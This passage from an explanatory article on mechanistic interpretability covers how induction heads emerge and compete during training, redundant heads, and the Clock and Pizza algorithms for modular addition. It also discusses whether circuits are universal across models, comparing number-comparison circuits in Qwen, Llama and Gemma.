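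The formula's predictions correlate with the observed number of tokens at 0.986. That correlation is somewhat inflated, because the predicted and observed values are both a number of steps multiplied by the same number of tokens per step, which varied from about 500 to 2 million. The effect of batch size is still clear without that multiplication, since induction heads emerged in fewer steps with every increase in batch size. Aoyama and colleagues also trained six of their settings with three seeds each, and the point at which induction heads emerged varied little between seeds.

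Longer contexts made induction heads appear earlier in these experiments, whereas Muşat and colleagues found that longer contexts delay them. Aoyama and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both results. A longer passage of real text gives the model more tokens per step and contains more repetition, but it also makes the right match harder to find. The first two effects seem to outweigh the third in web text, while in the toy task a longer context mainly adds distractors.

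### How one head gets ahead

The data can favour an induction head without favouring any particular head in a layer. Since a head's number has no effect on training, two heads in the same layer with identical initial weights would receive identical updates and stay identical, whatever the order of the data. Random initial weights are therefore needed to make the heads differ, although the data can still affect which one becomes the induction head.

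Singh and colleagues tested how much the eight heads in their model's second layer differ. They retrained the model from the same initial weights eight times, each time with only one of those heads switched on. Every head learned the task, but at different times, and all were slower than the eight heads together. Head 3 was the fastest alone, and it was also the first to emerge and the strongest when all eight trained together.

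Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads may be racing to reduce the loss. The order in which the other heads emerged fits this idea less well. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full model but the third slowest when trained alone. The researchers think that Head 3, once in place, may have helped Head 1 to learn. The experiment therefore links initial weights to later success only for the leading head in one model.

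The toy model of the loss drop shows how such a race could work. Suppose two heads contribute to the same output, and that all three parts of the first head have strength $x$ and all three parts of the second have strength $y$. Their combined output is $x^3 + y^3$, and

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (1 - x^3 - y^3)\,x^2, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = (1 - x^3 - y^3)\,y^2$$

The stronger head grows faster, and both stop growing when the error reaches zero. It follows that $1/y - 1/x$ never changes, which makes the outcome easy to calculate:

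| Starting strengths | Final share, first head | Final share, second head |
|---|---|---|
| 0.100 and 0.080 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.100 and 0.099 | 56% | 44% |

In this calculation, a head that starts with a modest lead takes on nearly the whole role, while two heads that start almost equal end up sharing it. Both outcomes occur in real models, but the calculation leaves out everything else a head learns to do and shows only that a race between heads could produce them.

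If two heads are about equally likely to take on a role, data order could decide which one does, since a few early batches might favour one over the other. The main PolyPythias seeds can't show how often this happens, because each one changes both the initial weights and the data order, but the four Pythia-160M runs that differ only in data order could. Each layer has 12 heads, so if exactly one head in a given layer held a role in each run, its index would match across all four by chance only once in 1,728 cases ($12^3$). Frequent matches would mean that initial weights usually determine which head takes on the role.

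A role's layer is also only partly fixed. A previous-token head must be in an earlier layer than the induction head that uses it, but a six-layer model has 15 pairs of layers that satisfy this condition, though some may be easier to learn than others. This range of options may be why previous-token heads in Pythia-14M emerge at similar times across seeds but in different layers.

### Spare heads and the possibility of migration

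Singh and colleagues' fully trained model had far more induction heads than it needed. It reached 98% accuracy with head 3 alone and did about as well with only the other seven heads. Removing any one of those seven made almost no difference. The earlier layer also had redundant heads, since each of its three previous-token heads could support at least one of the strongest induction heads by itself.

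The model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for this kind of redundancy. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout produced the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, and this result weakens that explanation. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the spare induction heads are always active and their contributions add up, whereas the backup name movers change what they do when the main name movers are missing, which is self-repair in a stricter sense.

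Either kind of backup could make migration possible. If two heads contribute 60% and 40% of a signal, training can change the split to 40% and 60% without affecting the loss, so a small influence could move the role. The gradual handover between agreement heads in Pythia-1B and the steady performance of Pythia-160M while its heads changed roles both fit this account, but neither tests it or shows what made the role move.

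Weight decay is one candidate, since it keeps acting after the loss has stopped improving. In the two-head toy model, however, it would tend to concentrate the role in whichever head is already stronger, because a single head performing the role alone has a total squared weight of 3, while two equal heads need 3.8 for the same output. The stronger head would lose the role only if it became useful for something else or if a head in a better position learned the role. Some early induction heads in Pythia do turn into function-vector heads, which would fit the first possibility.

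Clamping could test these ideas. Researchers could switch off the leading head halfway through training and see whether its eventual successor takes over earlier than usual, or remove the spare heads and see whether the leader keeps its role. Singh and colleagues used clamping to study how the circuit forms, so they have shown that the spare heads speed up learning, but not that these heads allow the role to move later.

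### One algorithm with many versions

Induction is nearly the only good way to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, but other tasks have several good solutions. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group, for example to find the result of two successive shuffles of five objects. They concluded that every network used the same general algorithm but the details varied from seed to seed.

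The algorithm relies on representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For hours on a clock, the matrices are rotations. Ten o'clock is a rotation of 300 degrees and three hours is 90, so together they make 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, or one o'clock. The network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, and multiplies them. It then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

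$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest for the right answer.

Most groups have several representations, and a network can use any of them or add up the scores from more than one. For the 120 ways of shuffling five objects, the simplest is the sign, which records only whether a shuffle is even or odd and so narrows the answer to 60 possibilities. The standard representation is larger and can identify the exact shuffle. Across 50 seeds these two were the most common, but some networks learned others, and the number each network learned also varied. In the main network Chughtai and colleagues analysed, the sign appeared after about 250 passes through the training data and the standard representation after about 50,000. The sign generally came first in other runs too, but the order of the rest was less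 predictable.

Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that networks share general principles but implement them in partly arbitrary ways. Strong universality would require every network to have the same features and circuits. Their networks learned the standard representation more often than a closely related one of the same size that would have performed better for the same total weight. How often a representation appears therefore partly reflects how easy it is to learn.

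### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found larger differences when they trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. The networks usually arranged the numbers around a circle, but they used the circle in two ways.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, as in the example of the hours. This requires multiplication, which attention can perform. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions instead. If $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle, the midpoint is

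$$\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint of $a$ and $b$ lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends on $a+b$, so the network can determine the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on $a-b$. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. The Pizza algorithm therefore works poorly for numbers that are opposite or nearly so, and networks compensate by using several circles with different spacing.

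Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. In a network with fixed attention weights, confidence in the right answer depended on the difference between the two numbers, as expected from the Pizza algorithm. For a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in that network's output, and the Clock formula explained 75%. A network with ordinary attention behaved more like a Clock. When the researchers varied attention strength and network width, the network's behavior switched sharply between Pizza and Clock. They report that small changes in settings or initial weights can change the algorithm, and that some networks run several imperfect Pizzas at once.

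However, whether the Clock and the Pizza count as two algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a method for identifying a number from several partial clues. Each group of neurons provides one clue by favouring a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the right answer is the one that all the groups favour. On this account, the two differ only in how they produce the clues.

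Claims about language models can be ambiguous in the same way. For example, Tigges and colleagues conclude that the IOI algorithm in Pythia stays the same through training. Their conclusion is about the kinds of heads involved, not the balance between them.

### Comparing numbers in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) looked for a shared circuit in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Four belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and the others are Meta's Llama3-8b and Google's Gemma2-9b. The prompts had the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and every model was right at least 98% of the time.

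The researchers swapped the two numbers to reverse the right answer, then patched heads from one version of the prompt into the other. A score of 0.37 means patching one head restored 37% of the difference in the model's preference between "Yes" and "No". In the Qwen models, they also patched paths from one head to another.

| Model | Strongest head | Second strongest | Strongest path between heads |
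|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7b | (17,1), 0.32 | (17,11), 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-3b | (24,5), 0.37 | (24,7), 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4b | (22,5), 0.33 | (23,0), 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7b | (18,15), 0.22 | (20,1), 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Llama3-8b | (15,4), 0.23 | (13,21), 0.09 | Not tested |
| Gemma2-9b | (25,8), 0.08 | (38,14), 0.07 | Not tested |

In Qwen2.5-3b, head (20,12) sends information to both (24,5) and (24,7). One of these contributes most to a neuron that promotes "Yes", and the other to a neuron that promotes "No". Bhardia and colleagues conclude that all four Qwen models share this structure, in which a few heads write a "greater than" signal that later neurons convert into an answer. In each model, the strongest head is between 61% and 67% of the way through the layers. In Llama and Gemma, the signal was already present before the strongest head's layer, so that head seems to pass on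 a comparison that the model made earlier.

All four Qwen models have one or two influential heads at about the same depth, but they are less alike in how their heads connect. The paths between heads are clear in the two smallest models and very weak in the other two, so the evidence for a shared wiring pattern ranges from much better than average to nearly absent.

The contrast with Llama is also less clear than the contrast with Gemma. Bhardia and colleagues say that no small group of heads stands out in either model, but Llama's strongest head scores 2.6 times as high as its second, a wider gap than in any of the Qwen models. The early signal is better evidence of a difference, but it depends on a limited test. The researchers projected the residual stream onto the two directions in which it varies most and checked whether the "Yes" and "No" prompts formed separate groups. This test would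 miss a signal in any other direction, so some Qwen models might also carry the comparison earlier than it seems.

Llama also tokenizes the numbers differently. The token positions in the experiment imply that it splits a four-digit number into two tokens, while the other models use one token per digit. Llama can therefore compare several digits at once, which might require a different circuit. Gemma tokenizes the numbers as Qwen does, so tokenization can't explain Gemma's more scattered pattern. The study has only one run of each model, so it can't separate the effects of training data, architecture and chance. Retraining one Qwen model from a new seed would show whether the structure shared by the Qwen models persists when the seed changes.

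### What toy tasks can tell us about language models

The modular addition and group experiments show that training can lead to different solutions even when the task is simple and the data are the same. We therefore can't safely assume that a circuit found in one language model exists in another just because both do the task well. But the toy tasks don't show how often circuits differ between language models. Several representations of a group may solve the task about equally well, so chance can easily determine which ones a network learns. Text may favour one solution much more strongly, as reliable repetition favours induction.

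Language models also learn thousands of tasks at once and reuse their heads. This could make circuits more alike, because a previous-token head that helps with many tasks will be available to any circuit. It could also make them more varied, because the circuit for a narrow task like IOI has to consist of whatever heads the rest of training has produced. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that there may be a "periodic table" of universal features, of which each network learns a selection, though they did not test language models. The closest test in a language model would be to find the complete IOI circuit in each PolyPythias seed and check whether the roles and their connections come from one limited set.
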